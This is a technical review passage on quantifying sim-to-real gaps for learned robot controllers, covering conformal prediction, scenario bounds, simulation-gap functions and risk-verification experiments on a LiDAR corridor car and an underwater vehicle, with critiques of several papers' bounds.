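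Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, used conformal margins to override a learned controller for the engine of a simulated F-16. In the harshest of four tests, 95% of runs met the airspeed requirement with the override, compared with 60% without it and 75% with a simple limit on how fast the throttle could change. Each percentage comes from 20 runs. The calibration data came from undisturbed flight, and nobody measured how far the harsh conditions shifted the distribution, so these results are evidence that the override helps, but not that its stated probability holds.

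### Adapting the margin instead of assuming a distance

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, do without the assumed distance. Their monitor checks each earlier prediction once the outcome is known and adjusts its target miss rate:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\gamma(\delta-e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the margin was too small and 0 otherwise. With $\delta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.005$, a miss lowers the target by 0.0045, which widens the margin, and a success raises it by 0.0005. The two balance at one miss for every nine successes.

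This works for any sequence of data because the target cannot drift far. Once the target falls to zero, the margin is infinite and the next prediction cannot miss. The share of misses over $T$ steps is therefore at most $0.1 + 21/T$, which is 20.5% for 200 steps.

The guarantee is also weaker because it covers only the average over time, so the misses may all occur at corners, where the car is most likely to crash. Robust conformal prediction bounds the probability of a miss for each new run, which is what an engineer wants before running the car.

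Lin, Dutta and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated version of the car in the corridor. They removed LiDAR rays or added noise, then estimated the total variation distance between the distributions of prediction errors in calibration and in use. It was 0.169 with three rays missing, 0.209 with five, and about 0.25 with heavy noise. For a simulated race car in traffic it reached 0.454. All of these estimates are too large for a monitor with $\delta=0.1$, which can only tolerate a distance below 0.1. Even undisturbed runs of the corridor car gave an estimate of 0.142. Some of that is probably an artefact, because the calibration set had only about 60 runs and used one randomly chosen moment from each, whereas the monitor makes predictions throughout a run.

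Adapting the margin did not always help. With five rays missing, the adaptive monitor caught 56% of upcoming violations, the same as ordinary conformal prediction. It caught 94% only when the team also retrained the predictor on runs it had predicted badly, and more of the alarms were then false. With heavy noise, adaptation alone raised detection from 90% to 96%.

In this study, robust conformal prediction covered 41% of undisturbed runs, while the ordinary version covered 92%. The robust margin is always at least as large as the ordinary one when both are computed from the same errors, so the lower coverage must come from something else in the set-up and is not evidence against the robust method.

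### Where the distance comes from

In most of this work, the distance is an assumption. Vincent and colleagues say that the right choice depends on the problem and may be challenging to make. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (Han, Vahs and Tumova, 2025) builds the same bounds into a controller for a simulated underwater vehicle and fixes the limit on the distance in advance. (Its printed formula for conditional value-at-risk subtracts the shift from $\varepsilon$ where it should add it, which makes the bound less cautious.) The drone paper treats $\epsilon$ as a setting that makes the monitor more robust, and estimates it only to check the theory.

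An engineer can calculate the distance in one situation, when the simulator is right about everything except the distribution of some input. The distributions of outcomes then cannot differ by more than the distributions of that input. Suppose the car's starting position is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in simulation and 11 in reality. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.046, so $s$ is at most 0.046 for every controller and every requirement. That is close to 0.05, the point at which value-at-risk at level 0.95 can no longer be bounded.

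Measuring errors in the simulator itself requires comparing real runs with simulated ones, and a few real runs give only a loose estimate of the distance between the two distributions. By the inequality behind the CVaR bound, $n$ real runs determine the real distribution only to within $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. With 59 real runs and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.16, even if the real costs match the simulated distribution perfectly. Getting it below 0.05 takes about 600 runs. But if none of the 59 real runs failed, they would be enough to certify a success rate of at least 95% with the same confidence, without using the simulator. The drone study has the same difficulty, because the 500 runs of the deployed system that the team used to estimate $\epsilon$ could have calibrated an ordinary monitor for that system.

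The distance is therefore worth estimating only if it also applies to something the engineer has not tested, such as the next controller. The theory does not establish that it does. The four-legged robot's sim-to-real gap differed greatly between gaits, even with the same hardware and simulator.

Likelihood ratios make use of a small real sample without requiring a single overall distance between the real and simulated distributions. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates the ratio for each run by comparing how densely real and simulated runs lie around it, then uses these ratios to weight the calibration data. The reweighting would be exact with the true ratios, but the estimates are rough, and the method cuts off very large ones to keep the calculation stable. It also requires that every outcome possible in deployment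 be possible in the training distribution.

The corridor violates that requirement because the simulated LiDAR never produces a reflection, so the ratio between whole runs cannot be bounded. The other distances can still account for reflections, because they compare only costs, and a crash has the same cost whatever caused it. However, they give a useful bound only if the shift is small enough. For a controller that is always safe in simulation but in only about 90% of real runs, $s$ is at least 0.1, and simulated runs can no longer bound the real value-at-risk at level 0.9. If the controller failed every real run, as one did once the metal was uncovered, $s$ would be 1.

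## Estimating the size of the gap from data

One-step error is the easiest form of the gap to measure on a real machine, because an afternoon of driving can give hundreds of comparisons between the robot and its model. An engineer can then add a disturbance of the measured size to the model and test controllers against it in simulation. It is harder to establish what the results imply about whole runs on the real machine.

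### The largest of N errors

Akella and colleagues connect their quadruped to its unicycle model through the two maps described earlier, $M_x$ for states and $M_u$ for commands. $M_u$ is the quadruped's own walking controller, which carries out a unicycle command $\hat u$. It runs 1,000 times a second, while the model updates ten times a second, so one model step corresponds to 100 steps of the robot. Let $O(x_0,\hat u)$ be the position and heading after those 100 steps, and let $\hat f$ be the model. The error is

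$$e(x_0,\hat u)=\big\|\,O(x_0,\hat u)-\hat f\big(M_x(x_0),\hat u\big)\big\| ,$$

and the gap $\Lambda$ is any number at least as large as $e$ for every state and command. Akella (2023), in *Reliable Controller Synthesis*, a doctoral thesis, tightens the definition to the smallest such number, $\Lambda=\sup e$.

Since nobody can test every state and command, Akella and colleagues draw $N$ pairs independently from a fixed distribution $\pi$ and solve

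$$\min_r\ r\quad\text{subject to}\quad r\ge e(x_0^j,\hat u^j),\qquad j=1,\dots,N .$$

This is a scenario program, an optimisation problem with a random sample of constraints in place of infinitely many. The general theory gives a guarantee that weakens as the number of unknowns grows. Here the only unknown is $r$, and the solution $\Lambda_N$ is simply the largest of the $N$ errors. The guarantee is

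$$P^N\Big[\,P_\pi\big(e\le\Lambda_N\big)\ge 1-\epsilon\,\Big]\ \ge\ 1-(1-\epsilon)^N .$$

The inner probability is over one new pair drawn from $\pi$, and the outer probability is the confidence, taken over the draw of the $N$ samples. This is the earlier run-count rule applied to steps, with $\tau=1-\epsilon$ and $\delta=(1-\epsilon)^N$. With 600 samples, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.5% of new steps exceed $\Lambda_N$, regardless of how many state variables the robot has.

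More samples can raise $\Lambda_N$ but never lower it, and it never exceeds the true $\Lambda$. Akella's claim that $\Lambda_N$ approaches $\Lambda$ as $N$ grows doesn't follow from the stated conditions, which require only that $\pi$ always produce valid states and commands. If $\pi$ never combines full speed with a sharp turn, no number of samples will reveal an error that occurs only under that combination.

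In the experiments, nobody knows $\pi$ exactly. The team picks a random position, drives the robot there with a separate controller, records its state on arrival and sends a random command. The robot then follows that command for a second or more, so the next sample starts from a place almost unrelated to the previous one. Target positions and commands are uniformly distributed, but the heading depends on how the robot arrived.

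### The uncertain model

The measured gap becomes a disturbance $d_j$ in the model:

$$\tilde x_{j+1}=\hat f(\tilde x_j,\hat u_j)+d_j,\qquad d_j\ \text{uniform on}\ \{d:\|d\|\le\Lambda_N\}.$$

To check a controller, Akella and colleagues run it in this model from random starting states and with random obstacle layouts, give each run a safety score, and record the lowest. By the same formula, 300 runs give 95% confidence that a new run will score at least as high as that minimum with probability 99%. They tried at least ten sets of controllers for each robot before choosing one. Correcting for ten candidates would take 525 runs each, and they ran 500, so the selection weakens the guarantee only slightly.

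The single number $\Lambda_N$ adds errors in metres to errors in radians. It was 0.198 on the Robotarium, a test bed of small wheeled robots. A robot there can drive less than a centimetre in one model step, so most of the 0.198 is probably heading error. But the disturbance set is a ball, so it also allows position jumps of almost 20 centimetres.

One guarantee bounds how often a real step leaves the disturbance set, and the other covers runs with disturbances drawn uniformly from that set. No theorem connects the two, and Akella and colleagues conclude only that a controller that passes should likely be safe on the hardware.

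### From one step to a whole run

The guarantee for $\Lambda_N$ covers a single new step from $\pi$, but the simulated runs last up to 200 steps. If each step has a 0.5% chance of exceeding the bound and the steps are independent, only $0.995^{200}$, or about 37%, of 200-step runs stay within it at every step. Real steps aren't independent, and without that assumption the share could be anything from zero, if exactly one step in every run exceeds the bound, to 99.5%, if every step exceeds it in 0.5% of the runs and none does in the rest.

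A run whose error exceeds $\Lambda_N$ doesn't necessarily crash, so 37% is not an estimate of the success rate. An error slightly above the bound usually does no harm, and the controller can correct it on the next step. But the theorem doesn't limit how far the error can exceed the bound.

The engineer could choose a smaller $\epsilon$. The probability that at least one of 200 steps is bad is at most the sum of their separate probabilities (the union bound), so covering 95% of runs requires an $\epsilon$ of 0.00025, which takes 11,982 sampled steps at 95% confidence. If the engineer instead runs the controller 59 times, for a total of 11,800 steps, and no run fails, they can certify a 95% success rate directly, without any model. As with the distance between distributions, sampling steps is worthwhile only if the engineer can reuse the samples for other controllers.

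Reuse is difficult because controllers differ in how often they visit each state. Suppose the samples are spread evenly over a floor of 25 square metres, and the controller spends half its time in one square metre beside an obstacle, which is 12.5 times the share of samples taken there. If all the bad steps occur in that square metre, the controller exceeds the bound on 6.25% of its steps instead of 0.5%, or on 12.5 steps in an average run. Commands cause the same problem because many controllers drive at full speed most of the time, while the samples were spread over all speeds.

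Drawing the disturbances uniformly at random is a separate weakness, because a constant push can do more harm than random ones, which mostly cancel. The scalar loop from earlier keeps 0.9 of its error at each step. If each step also adds one coordinate of a new disturbance drawn uniformly from a three-dimensional ball of radius $r$, the error has a standard deviation of about $r$ and practically never reaches $5r$. A constant push of size $r$ drives the error to $10r$. A misaligned wheel or an uneven load is much more like a constant push than like noise. Reachability analysis or another worst-case method would remove this weakness but would be more cautious.

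### Scoring whole runs

Bakhtiaridoust, Baumann and Deka (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction*, argue that ordinary calibration fails for dynamical systems because successive data points depend on each other, the distribution of states changes over time, and prediction errors accumulate. They calibrate on independent samples from the system's long-run distribution, then use a Lipschitz constant to extend the one-step bound over several steps. This addresses the mismatch in the proportions of states if the system settles into such a distribution. A new controller would generally lead to a different long-run distribution and require new samples.

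The thesis instead uses the Surface-at-Risk, which gives the value-at-risk of the one-step error at each model state. During operation, the method groups the errors measured at $N$ consecutive states. If the errors are independent, at least one exceeds the value-at-risk at level $\tau$ for its own state with probability at least $1-\tau^N$, even if every state has a different distribution. Akella also assumes that the value-at-risk changes little between nearby states, and fits a smooth surface by Gaussian process regression, which estimates an unknown function from noisy samples. Because the data come from the controller in use, the proportions are now right, but the robot has to operate before the surface exists. A gust of wind that lasts for several steps would also violate the independence assumption.

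The most direct solution is to treat a whole run as one sample. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) replaces the union bound, which is loose, with one score per held-out trajectory, and uses tuned parameters to tighten the resulting region. Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, apply the idea to the difference between a model and the true system. They draw random planning problems, each with its own start, goal and obstacles, and plan routes on the nominal model. They then execute the same commands on the true system and record the largest deviation over each run.

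This deviation is the trajectory error. With 100 calibration problems and a target of 90%, the bound $\hat q$ is the 91st smallest score. For a new problem, the planner enlarges every obstacle and shrinks the goal by $\hat q$. If the true run stays within $\hat q$ of the planned one, it avoids the real obstacles and ends in the real goal. This method needs no union bound or Lipschitz constant. The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a lower probability. To guarantee 90% with 95% confidence, the engineer would use the 96th smallest score, as in the earlier bound on value-at-risk.

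Each score should be the worst deviation over every command sequence that solves the problem on the nominal model. Natraj and colleagues try only ten sequences per problem, so the score may be too low. The guarantee also averages over all problems, but the robot moves only when the planner finds a route around the enlarged obstacles. If the planner succeeded on half the problems, up to 20% of the routes it returned could break a bound meant to hold on 90% of problems.

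Neither weakness appeared in their tests, which used only simulated systems. With a target of 90%, every plan returned for a planar quadrotor succeeded, compared with about 55% of plans that ignored the gap. The commands came from a fixed plan without feedback, which makes deviations large. One test vehicle was up to 20% slower than its model, so it could stop as much as 3 units short on a straight 15-unit route. Allowing for that error would reduce the goal's radius from 5 units to 2.

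### Gaps that vary with state and command

A single bound on the gap has to be as large as the worst error anywhere. If a robot follows its model well at low speed and badly at high speed, a controller designed with that bound has to allow for the high-speed error even at low speed. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2024) therefore introduced the simulation-gap function $\gamma_i(x,u)$, which bounds the one-step error in coordinate $i$ separately for each state and command.

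They choose $N$ states so that every possible state lies within a distance $h$ of one of them. From each chosen state, they run the nominal model and a detailed simulator for one step with each of $M$ possible commands. They also pick some basis functions $p_i(x,u)$, such as a constant, the speed or the square of an angle, and look for a weighted sum $q_i^\top p_i$ that is at least as large as every measured error. Among all such sums, an optimiser finds one with the lowest peak. To cover the states in between, they add a term that depends on the spacing:

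$$\big|\hat f_i(x,u)-f_i(x,u)\big|\ \le\ \gamma_i(x,u)=q_i^\top p_i(x,u)+(L_1+L_2)\,h .$$

In these papers, $f$ is the nominal model and $\hat f$ is the simulator. $L_1$ limits how fast the measured error can change with the state, and $L_2$ does the same for the fitted function. A denser set of states (smaller $h$) makes the extra term smaller. For a simulated pendulum, reducing $h$ from 0.011 to 0.0022 lowered the largest gap in velocity from 0.203 to 0.056. With two state variables, this reduction in $h$ takes about 25 times as many states.

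Sangeerth and colleagues describe the bound as 100% correct, unlike the probabilistic guarantee for a single number. This holds only if $L_1$ is a valid upper bound, and they estimate it from the same kind of data. According to *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026), data cannot provide an upper bound on a Lipschitz constant unless they include every point, because the steepest change may lie between samples. Data can give only a lower confidence bound, which may serve as an estimate. A patch of wet floor narrower than the spacing between samples could therefore cause an error that neither the measurements nor the extra term would include. The bound is certain only if the smoothness assumption is correct, just as a robust control guarantee is certain only if the real system lies within the assumed set.

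The fitted function may also barely vary, because the optimisation minimises only its peak. The lowest possible peak is the largest measured error, so a constant equal to that error is optimal, as is any function that lies between the measured errors and that constant. Minimising the function's average height would favour a closer fit. In a 2026 application to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, the fitted bound for one position coordinate was $0.00081\,u_1+0.112$, which varies by less than 2% as the speed $u_1$ ranges from −1 to 1.

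### A neural network in place of basis functions

A poor choice of basis functions can make the bound too cautious. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, replace the weighted sum with a neural network and allow commands from a continuous range instead of a finite list. The samples must now cover the commands as well, with spacing $h_u$ in addition to the spacing $h_x$ for states. The bound is the network's output plus

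$$L_1\sqrt{h_x^2+h_u^2}+L_{2x}h_x+L_{2u}h_u .$$

Here $L_1$ is a property of the network, and training enforces it through a matrix condition on the weights, so it doesn't have to be estimated. $L_{2x}$ and $L_{2u}$, which describe how fast the error changes with the state and the command, are still estimated from data.

For a simulated robot with wheels that let it drive sideways, the network's output at the samples was at most 0.11 in one coordinate. The network's Lipschitz constant was 10 and the spacings were 0.01 and 0.014, so the first term of the margin added to the output is 0.17 and the whole margin is about 0.20. The final bound is therefore at least 0.20 at every sample point. A constant bound would have been tighter, because no measured error exceeded 0.11 and a constant needs only the last two terms to cover the points between samples, which gives about 0.135 everywhere. Allowing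 the network to change more steeply increases the first term, so the added flexibility helps only if the spacing is very fine. Collecting the data and training at these spacings already took about a day and a half.

*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) trains a network to estimate the local size and shape of a learned model's errors, without needing a dense grid. It then uses weighted conformal prediction to scale the estimate into a bound that holds with high probability. The approach assumes that nearby states and commands have similar errors. Because disturbances may push the robot away from the planned state, the method must extend the bound to the states around it.

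### Randomness around the mean

Both kinds of gap function so far assume a deterministic simulator. In 2026, Sangeerth and colleagues extended the method to a simulator with random noise $w$, but they bound only the error in the average next state:

$$\big|\mathbb E_w \hat f_i(x,u,w)-f_i(x,u)\big|\le\gamma_i(x,u).$$

They repeat each combination of state and command $n$ times and average the results. If the variance of the next state is at most $V$, Chebyshev's inequality says that the average of the $n$ repeats is off by more than $\delta$ with probability at most

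$$\frac{V}{\delta^2 n}.$$

The method adds $\delta$ to the measured error before fitting the function, then adds a Lipschitz term for the spacing between the chosen states and another small margin for sampling error.

The noise affects this bound only by making the average uncertain, so with unlimited repeats $\gamma$ no longer reflects the noise at all. If a robot veers ten centimetres left in half its steps and ten centimetres right in the other half, its average error is zero, although every step is off by ten centimetres. Chebyshev's inequality can also cover individual steps. With the paper's variance bound of 0.007 for the TurtleBot's position, an interval that contains 95% of next positions has to extend 0.37 either side of the mean in each coordinate, however many repeats are run.

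The paper therefore guarantees that the expected trajectory meets the requirement and leaves the true trajectory to future work. An average trajectory is a poor guide to safety because it can avoid a collision even when every run ends in one. For example, if half the runs hit the left wall of a corridor and half hit the right, their average goes down the middle.

Even the guarantee about the average doesn't follow from the one-step bound alone. Suppose a robot's heading is normally distributed around straight ahead with a standard deviation of 0.5 radians. On average it advances 88% as far as a robot that points straight ahead, but the model, evaluated at the average heading, predicts the full distance. The bound limits the model's error from each actual state. It doesn't limit the error introduced by applying the model to the average state instead of averaging its predictions over the actual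 states. In simulated trials, the new TurtleBot controller avoided every collision. The theorem doesn't explain this result, but the larger safety margins might.

The proof doesn't show that all the measured averages are accurate at once, which the fitted function requires. Chebyshev's inequality holds for one combination of state and command at a time. Sangeerth and colleagues take a supremum over the separate probabilities, but this doesn't give the joint probability. If each of a million averages has a 0.3% chance of being wrong, about 3,000 of them may be wrong.

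A union bound would fix the argument, but with Chebyshev's inequality it would require an impractical number of repeats. For two billion combinations, the paper's variance bound and a tolerance of 0.01, reaching 95% confidence would take about three trillion repeats of each combination. If the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with the same variance bound, the failure probability falls exponentially with the number of repeats, and about 3,500 of each are enough.

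Some of the printed figures for the TurtleBot are also inconsistent. With a variance bound of 0.007, a tolerance of 0.01 and 1,000 repeats, Chebyshev's inequality gives a failure probability of 0.07, but the paper reports 0.0028. Recalculating all the terms lowers the overall guarantee from 95.95% to about 57%. The bound on the gap allows an error of 0.112 in each position coordinate per step, while the robot can drive at most 0.01 per step. A disturbance that large could always push the robot away from its target, so no controller could guarantee that it arrives. The paper reports a controller that does, so a constant or a time step is probably misprinted.

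### What the data cost

The methods differ most in what they cover and in how much data they need. In the table, $N$ is the number of sampled pairs in the first row and the number of sampled states in the next three.

| Method | What the bound covers | One-step comparisons | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled error | One new step, with a stated probability and confidence | $N$, in any dimension | New steps come from the sampling distribution |
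| Deterministic gap function | Every state, and every command on a finite list | $N\times M$ | No noise; a valid Lipschitz constant |
| Neural gap function | Every state, and every command in a range | $N\times M$, with $M$ covering the range | No noise; valid Lipschitz constants |
| Stochastic gap function | The average next state, for every state and listed command | $N\times M\times n$ | Valid Lipschitz constants and variance bound |

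For the three gap functions, $N$ grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The stochastic TurtleBot example has three state variables, two for position in a square of side 4 and one for heading. The stated spacing is 0.017, and by volume alone, covering the state set with balls of that radius takes at least 4.9 million balls. With 441 commands and 1,000 repeats, that comes to about two trillion simulator steps. The paper reports 8.7 hours of data collection on one desktop computer, which would mean almost 70 million steps a second. Either the samples were much sparser than the theorem requires, or the team used a shortcut that the paper doesn't describe. The pendulum example, with two state variables, needs at least 170 million steps, which is far more plausible for the reported 0.4 hours.

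In all three papers on gap functions, a detailed simulator stands in for reality. They measure the difference between a simple model and Gazebo or PyBullet, another physics simulator, on the assumption that the simulator is close to the real machine. The error on the real machine is at most

$$\big|f_{\text{real}}-f\big|\ \le\ \big|f_{\text{real}}-\hat f\,\big|+\gamma ,$$

and none of them measures the first term on the right. Sangeerth and Jagtap plan to extend their method to the real world, and the stochastic paper likewise leaves measuring the gap with real data to future work.

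That extension is difficult because it needs a lot of data, and a robot has to drive to each starting state, which a simulator can set instantly. If each sample took ten seconds, collecting the 600 samples for a single number would take less than two hours, but sampling every combination of the TurtleBot's states and commands once would take almost 700 years.

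## Experiments that transfer controllers between simulators

Many researchers test their methods on a second simulator instead of a physical machine. They design a controller on a simple model, run it in a more detailed one, and treat the detailed one as the real system. This avoids damage to hardware, and because a simulator can put a robot in any starting state immediately, researchers can start both systems from the same state and compare paired runs. They can also generate enough runs to measure the perturbed system's risk almost exactly and compare a bound with it. Cleaveland and colleagues generated 50,000 runs of the corridor car for each combination of six controllers and three LiDAR models. At seven seconds a run, a physical car would have to drive non-stop for 73 days to produce all 900,000 runs.

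### Six controllers and three LiDAR models

All six controllers are small neural networks that learned to drive with an ideal LiDAR model, which returns the true distance along each of 21 rays plus a little noise. Cleaveland and colleagues used two training algorithms, DDPG and TD3, and layers of 64 or 128 neurons. Some networks have the same algorithm and size, and differ only because training is random.

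The two perturbed systems replace only the sensor. The dropped-ray model loses five random rays for a whole run, which is crude because real reflections come and go as the car moves. The learned model is a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces artificial data while another learns to distinguish them from real data. It was trained on scans from the physical car, so it can reproduce the false readings of that hallway.

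To check how realistic the simulated scans were, the team fed real and simulated scans to each controller and compared the distributions of the resulting steering commands. Depending on the controller, the Wasserstein distance between real and simulated commands was 2.0 to 7.6 for the ideal model and 0.9 to 2.4 for the learned one. The dropped-ray model was no more realistic than the ideal one by this test, since it was slightly closer to reality for three controllers and slightly further away for the other three. The team didn't know the real car's exact positions, so the test uses only the first three seconds of each real run, when the car was still on the straight, and leaves out the corner.

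The table gives the robustness risk at the 90% level, in metres. Negative values are safe.

| Controller | VaR, ideal | VaR, dropped-ray | VaR, learned | CVaR, ideal | CVaR, dropped-ray | CVaR, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0907 | 0.1113 | 0.1222 | −0.0802 | 0.1518 | 0.1666 |
| 2 | −0.0589 | 0.0840 | 0.0853 | −0.0436 | 0.1259 | 0.1213 |
| 3 | −0.0366 | 0.1649 | 0.1188 | −0.0303 | 0.2008 | 0.1840 |
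| 4 | −0.0905 | 0.0263 | 0.1060 | −0.0791 | 0.1064 | 0.1521 |
| 5 | −0.0668 | 0.0413 | 0.0801 | −0.0562 | 0.0945 | 0.1059 |
| 6 | −0.0498 | 0.0300 | 0.0545 | −0.0435 | 0.0782 | 0.1032 |

All six controllers are safe on the ideal model and unsafe on the other two. An engineer who chose Controller 1 because it had the lowest value-at-risk on the ideal model would have ended up with the highest value-at-risk on the learned one. The rank correlation between the controllers' values-at-risk on these two models is about −0.37, but six controllers are too few to establish that the order reverses.

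Controllers 1 and 4 are the same size and were trained with the same algorithm. On the ideal model, their values-at-risk differ by a fifth of a millimetre. With dropped rays, the value for controller 1 is four times that for controller 4, and there is no sign of this difference in the ideal results.

Cleaveland and colleagues suggest that the least risky controller on the nominal system is likely to do best on the real one, and write that their experiments confirm this. The car is a counterexample, and they acknowledge that its ideal results correlate little with the others. Aljalbout and colleagues treat correlation between simulated and real results as a separate test of a simulator. Even if controllers from the simulator do well in reality on average, a low correlation means that improvements in simulation may not carry over. Engineers then have to try most changes on the robot, which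 simulation is meant to avoid.

The dropped-ray model was much better at predicting how the controllers would rank on the learned model, with a rank correlation of 0.60 for value-at-risk and 0.94 for conditional value-at-risk, even though its steering commands were no more realistic than the ideal model's. A crude model of the right fault may be enough for choosing a controller, but the evidence comes from six networks in one corridor.

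Conditional value-at-risk probably did better because of controller 4. That controller has the lowest value-at-risk with dropped rays, but its worst tenth of runs is bad. Its conditional value-at-risk is eight centimetres higher than its value-at-risk, the largest difference among the six controllers. On the learned model it drops to fourth place. Cleaveland and colleagues make the same point from their plots, where controller 4 looks very good until the risk level approaches the extreme tail.

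They also write that the controllers do better with dropped rays than on the learned model, and attribute this to the dropped-ray model's similarity to the ideal one. But controller 3 has a lower risk on the learned model by both measures, and controller 2 does by conditional value-at-risk.

### Bounds for the car

To test their theorems, Cleaveland and colleagues took the dropped-ray model as the nominal system and the learned model as the perturbed one. For each controller, they ran 5,000 pairs of simulations, with both runs in a pair starting from the same random conditions, and recorded the trajectory error between them. They then added an allowance to the dropped-ray risk, using either the value-at-risk of the trajectory error or the largest error in the sample. The next table compares both allowances with the actual rise in value-at-risk, which is the observed risk verification gap.

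| Controller | Observed rise in VaR | Allowance: VaR of the error | Allowance: largest sampled error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0109 | 1.91 | 2.57 |
| 2 | 0.0013 | 1.75 | 2.84 |
| 3 | −0.0461 | 1.40 | 2.74 |
| 4 | 0.0797 | 1.56 | 2.93 |
| 5 | 0.0388 | 0.89 | 2.72 |
| 6 | 0.0245 | 0.78 | 2.81 |

Every bound holds, but the bounds are much looser than Cleaveland and colleagues suggest when they call them "a bit larger" than the risks. The risk never rises by more than 8 centimetres, while the bounds allow for a rise of at least 78. The corridor's geometry limits the car's cost to 0.3, but the bounds on value-at-risk start at 0.81. Those bounds are therefore less informative than the geometry, and no result on the learned model could have violated them.

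The results are similar for conditional value-at-risk, which the theorem covers. The risk rises by at most 0.046, while the allowances range from 1.55 to 2.40. The theorem doesn't cover value-at-risk, but the repaired inequality would give bounds for it at least as large as those from the table.

The ranking corollary never applies here because it requires a lead of more than 5 metres. The largest lead between any two controllers is 0.14 metres with dropped rays and 0.05 metres on the ideal model.

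Cleaveland and colleagues still see a practical use for the bounds, because those based on the distribution of the error rank controllers 5 and 6 first, as the learned model does. But the allowances are so much larger than the dropped-ray risks that removing those risks from the calculation would not change the order of the six bounds. Measuring the errors also took 5,000 runs per controller on the learned model, more than enough to rank the controllers directly.

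The paper reports the largest of 5,000 sampled trajectory errors as the supremum, but a new pair could exceed it. This hardly matters for value-at-risk, because the run-count rule gives 95% confidence that at most 0.06% of new pairs exceed the sampled maximum, and evaluating the nominal risk at level 0.9006 instead of 0.9 accounts for them. For conditional value-at-risk, accounting for those rare pairs would require an upper bound on the cost.

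### An underwater vehicle

The paper's other case study, the underwater vehicle that has to keep the right distance from a pipeline, went better. The perturbed system is a physics engine built on Gazebo that runs in real time, which is far too slow for training a neural network. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore used data from the engine to fit a linear model of how the vehicle's heading, speed and depth respond to commands. They added equations for the vehicle's position and trained four controllers on the combined model.

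The controllers are named 10, 15, 30 and 50, after the safe range of distances in their training reward. Each made 5,000 runs on the linear model and 300 on the engine. A run lasts three minutes, so 300 runs take 15 hours.

| Controller | VaR, linear model | VaR, physics engine | Observed rise | Allowance: VaR of the error | Resulting bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10.12 | −7.94 | 2.18 | 15.33 | 5.21 |
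| 15 | −1.89 | 5.08 | 6.97 | 29.98 | 28.09 |
| 30 | −8.29 | −6.03 | 2.25 | 15.60 | 7.32 |
| 50 | −10.07 | −8.40 | 1.67 | 15.78 | 5.71 |

The controllers rank almost the same on both systems. Only controllers 10 and 50 swap places, and they were 0.05 apart on the linear model. The order is identical when the controllers are ranked by conditional value-at-risk.

*Physical AI* describes a measure for such comparisons, the mean maximum rank violation, which penalises a simulator for misordering two controllers in proportion to how much they really differ. It takes the largest real difference between each controller and any controller it is misordered with, then averages these differences over all controllers. Applied to value-at-risk, the measure is 0.23 for the vehicle, or 2% of the spread between its best and worst controllers. For the car, when the ideal LiDAR is replaced with the learned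 one, the measure is 4.5 centimetres, or two thirds of the spread, and ten of the fifteen pairs of controllers are in the wrong order.

The likely reason is that the linear model comes from the physics engine's data, so it contains a simplified form of the behaviour that matters. The ideal LiDAR model, by contrast, leaves out the fault.

The bounds are also tighter than the car's, with allowances of about four to nine times the observed rise. But they still certify no controller as safe, because all four are positive, although controllers 10, 30 and 50 are safe at the 90% level according to the estimates on the engine. Certifying controller 10 would require an allowance below 10.1, but the actual allowance is 15.3. Using the largest sampled error gives bounds between 10.4 and 39.4. The ranking corollary fails here too, because it requires a lead of more than 45 and the largest is about 8.

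Controller 30 shows that value-at-risk can miss severe failures. Its value-at-risk on the engine is −6.03, but its conditional value-at-risk is 8.78, so the worst tenth of its runs break the requirement badly on average. Its conditional value-at-risk on the linear model was −5.27, which gave no indication of these failures. This is the only case in either study where the allowance is within a factor of two of the actual rise (26.7 against 14.1), so the allowance was not absurdly cautious for this controller.

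The engine's figures are less certain than the car's because they come from only 300 runs, and the paper's formula for value-at-risk requires about 890 to give any bound. The sorted-cost method would have given a bound equal to the 279th-lowest of the 300 costs.

### Why the allowances are so large

More runs would not have tightened these bounds by much. Qin and colleagues varied the number of pairs they used to compute a bound meant to cover 95% of trajectory errors for their simple simulated car. With 50 pairs, the bound was 0.783 and covered 98.7% of 1,000 new pairs. With 3,000 pairs, it was 0.712 and covered 95.2%. The smaller sample made the bound 10% larger, whereas the corridor car's allowances are too large by a factor of at least 19.

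Part of the excess may come from chance, because the paired corridor runs shared their starting conditions but the two LiDAR models produce different random faults. Comparing the dropped-ray model with itself would show how much of the trajectory error comes from chance rather than from the difference between the models.

The rest has to do with what the trajectory error includes. The paper's distance combines the car's position, speed and heading, which make up its state. A car that has turned the corner differs from one still on the straight by up to 1.57 radians in heading alone, even if both are safe. Harmless delay also adds to the error, and in the underwater vehicle's runs it can build up over three minutes.

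The proof of the theorem doesn't need any of this. It uses the trajectory error only to limit how much the signed distance $s$ to the unsafe states can change. An engineer who has paired runs can measure that change directly:

$$\Gamma_s=\sup_t\big|s(\overline X(t))-s(X(t))\big|\;\le\;\sup_t\big\|\overline X(t)-X(t)\big\| .$$

The rest of the argument still holds with $\Gamma_s$ in place of the trajectory error, so the bound remains valid and can only become tighter. For the vehicle, $\Gamma_s$ would measure the difference between the two versions' distances from the pipe at each moment, regardless of how far along the pipe each had travelled. For the car, it would measure the difference between the two distances from the wall, which the corridor's dimensions limit. The drawback is that $\Gamma_s$ applies to only one requirement, whereas a bound on the trajectory error applies to all of them.

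Comparing only the robustness values of the two runs would be tighter still, but it requires measuring the perturbed system's outcomes, and an engineer who has those measurements no longer needs a bound.

### Trials of gap functions

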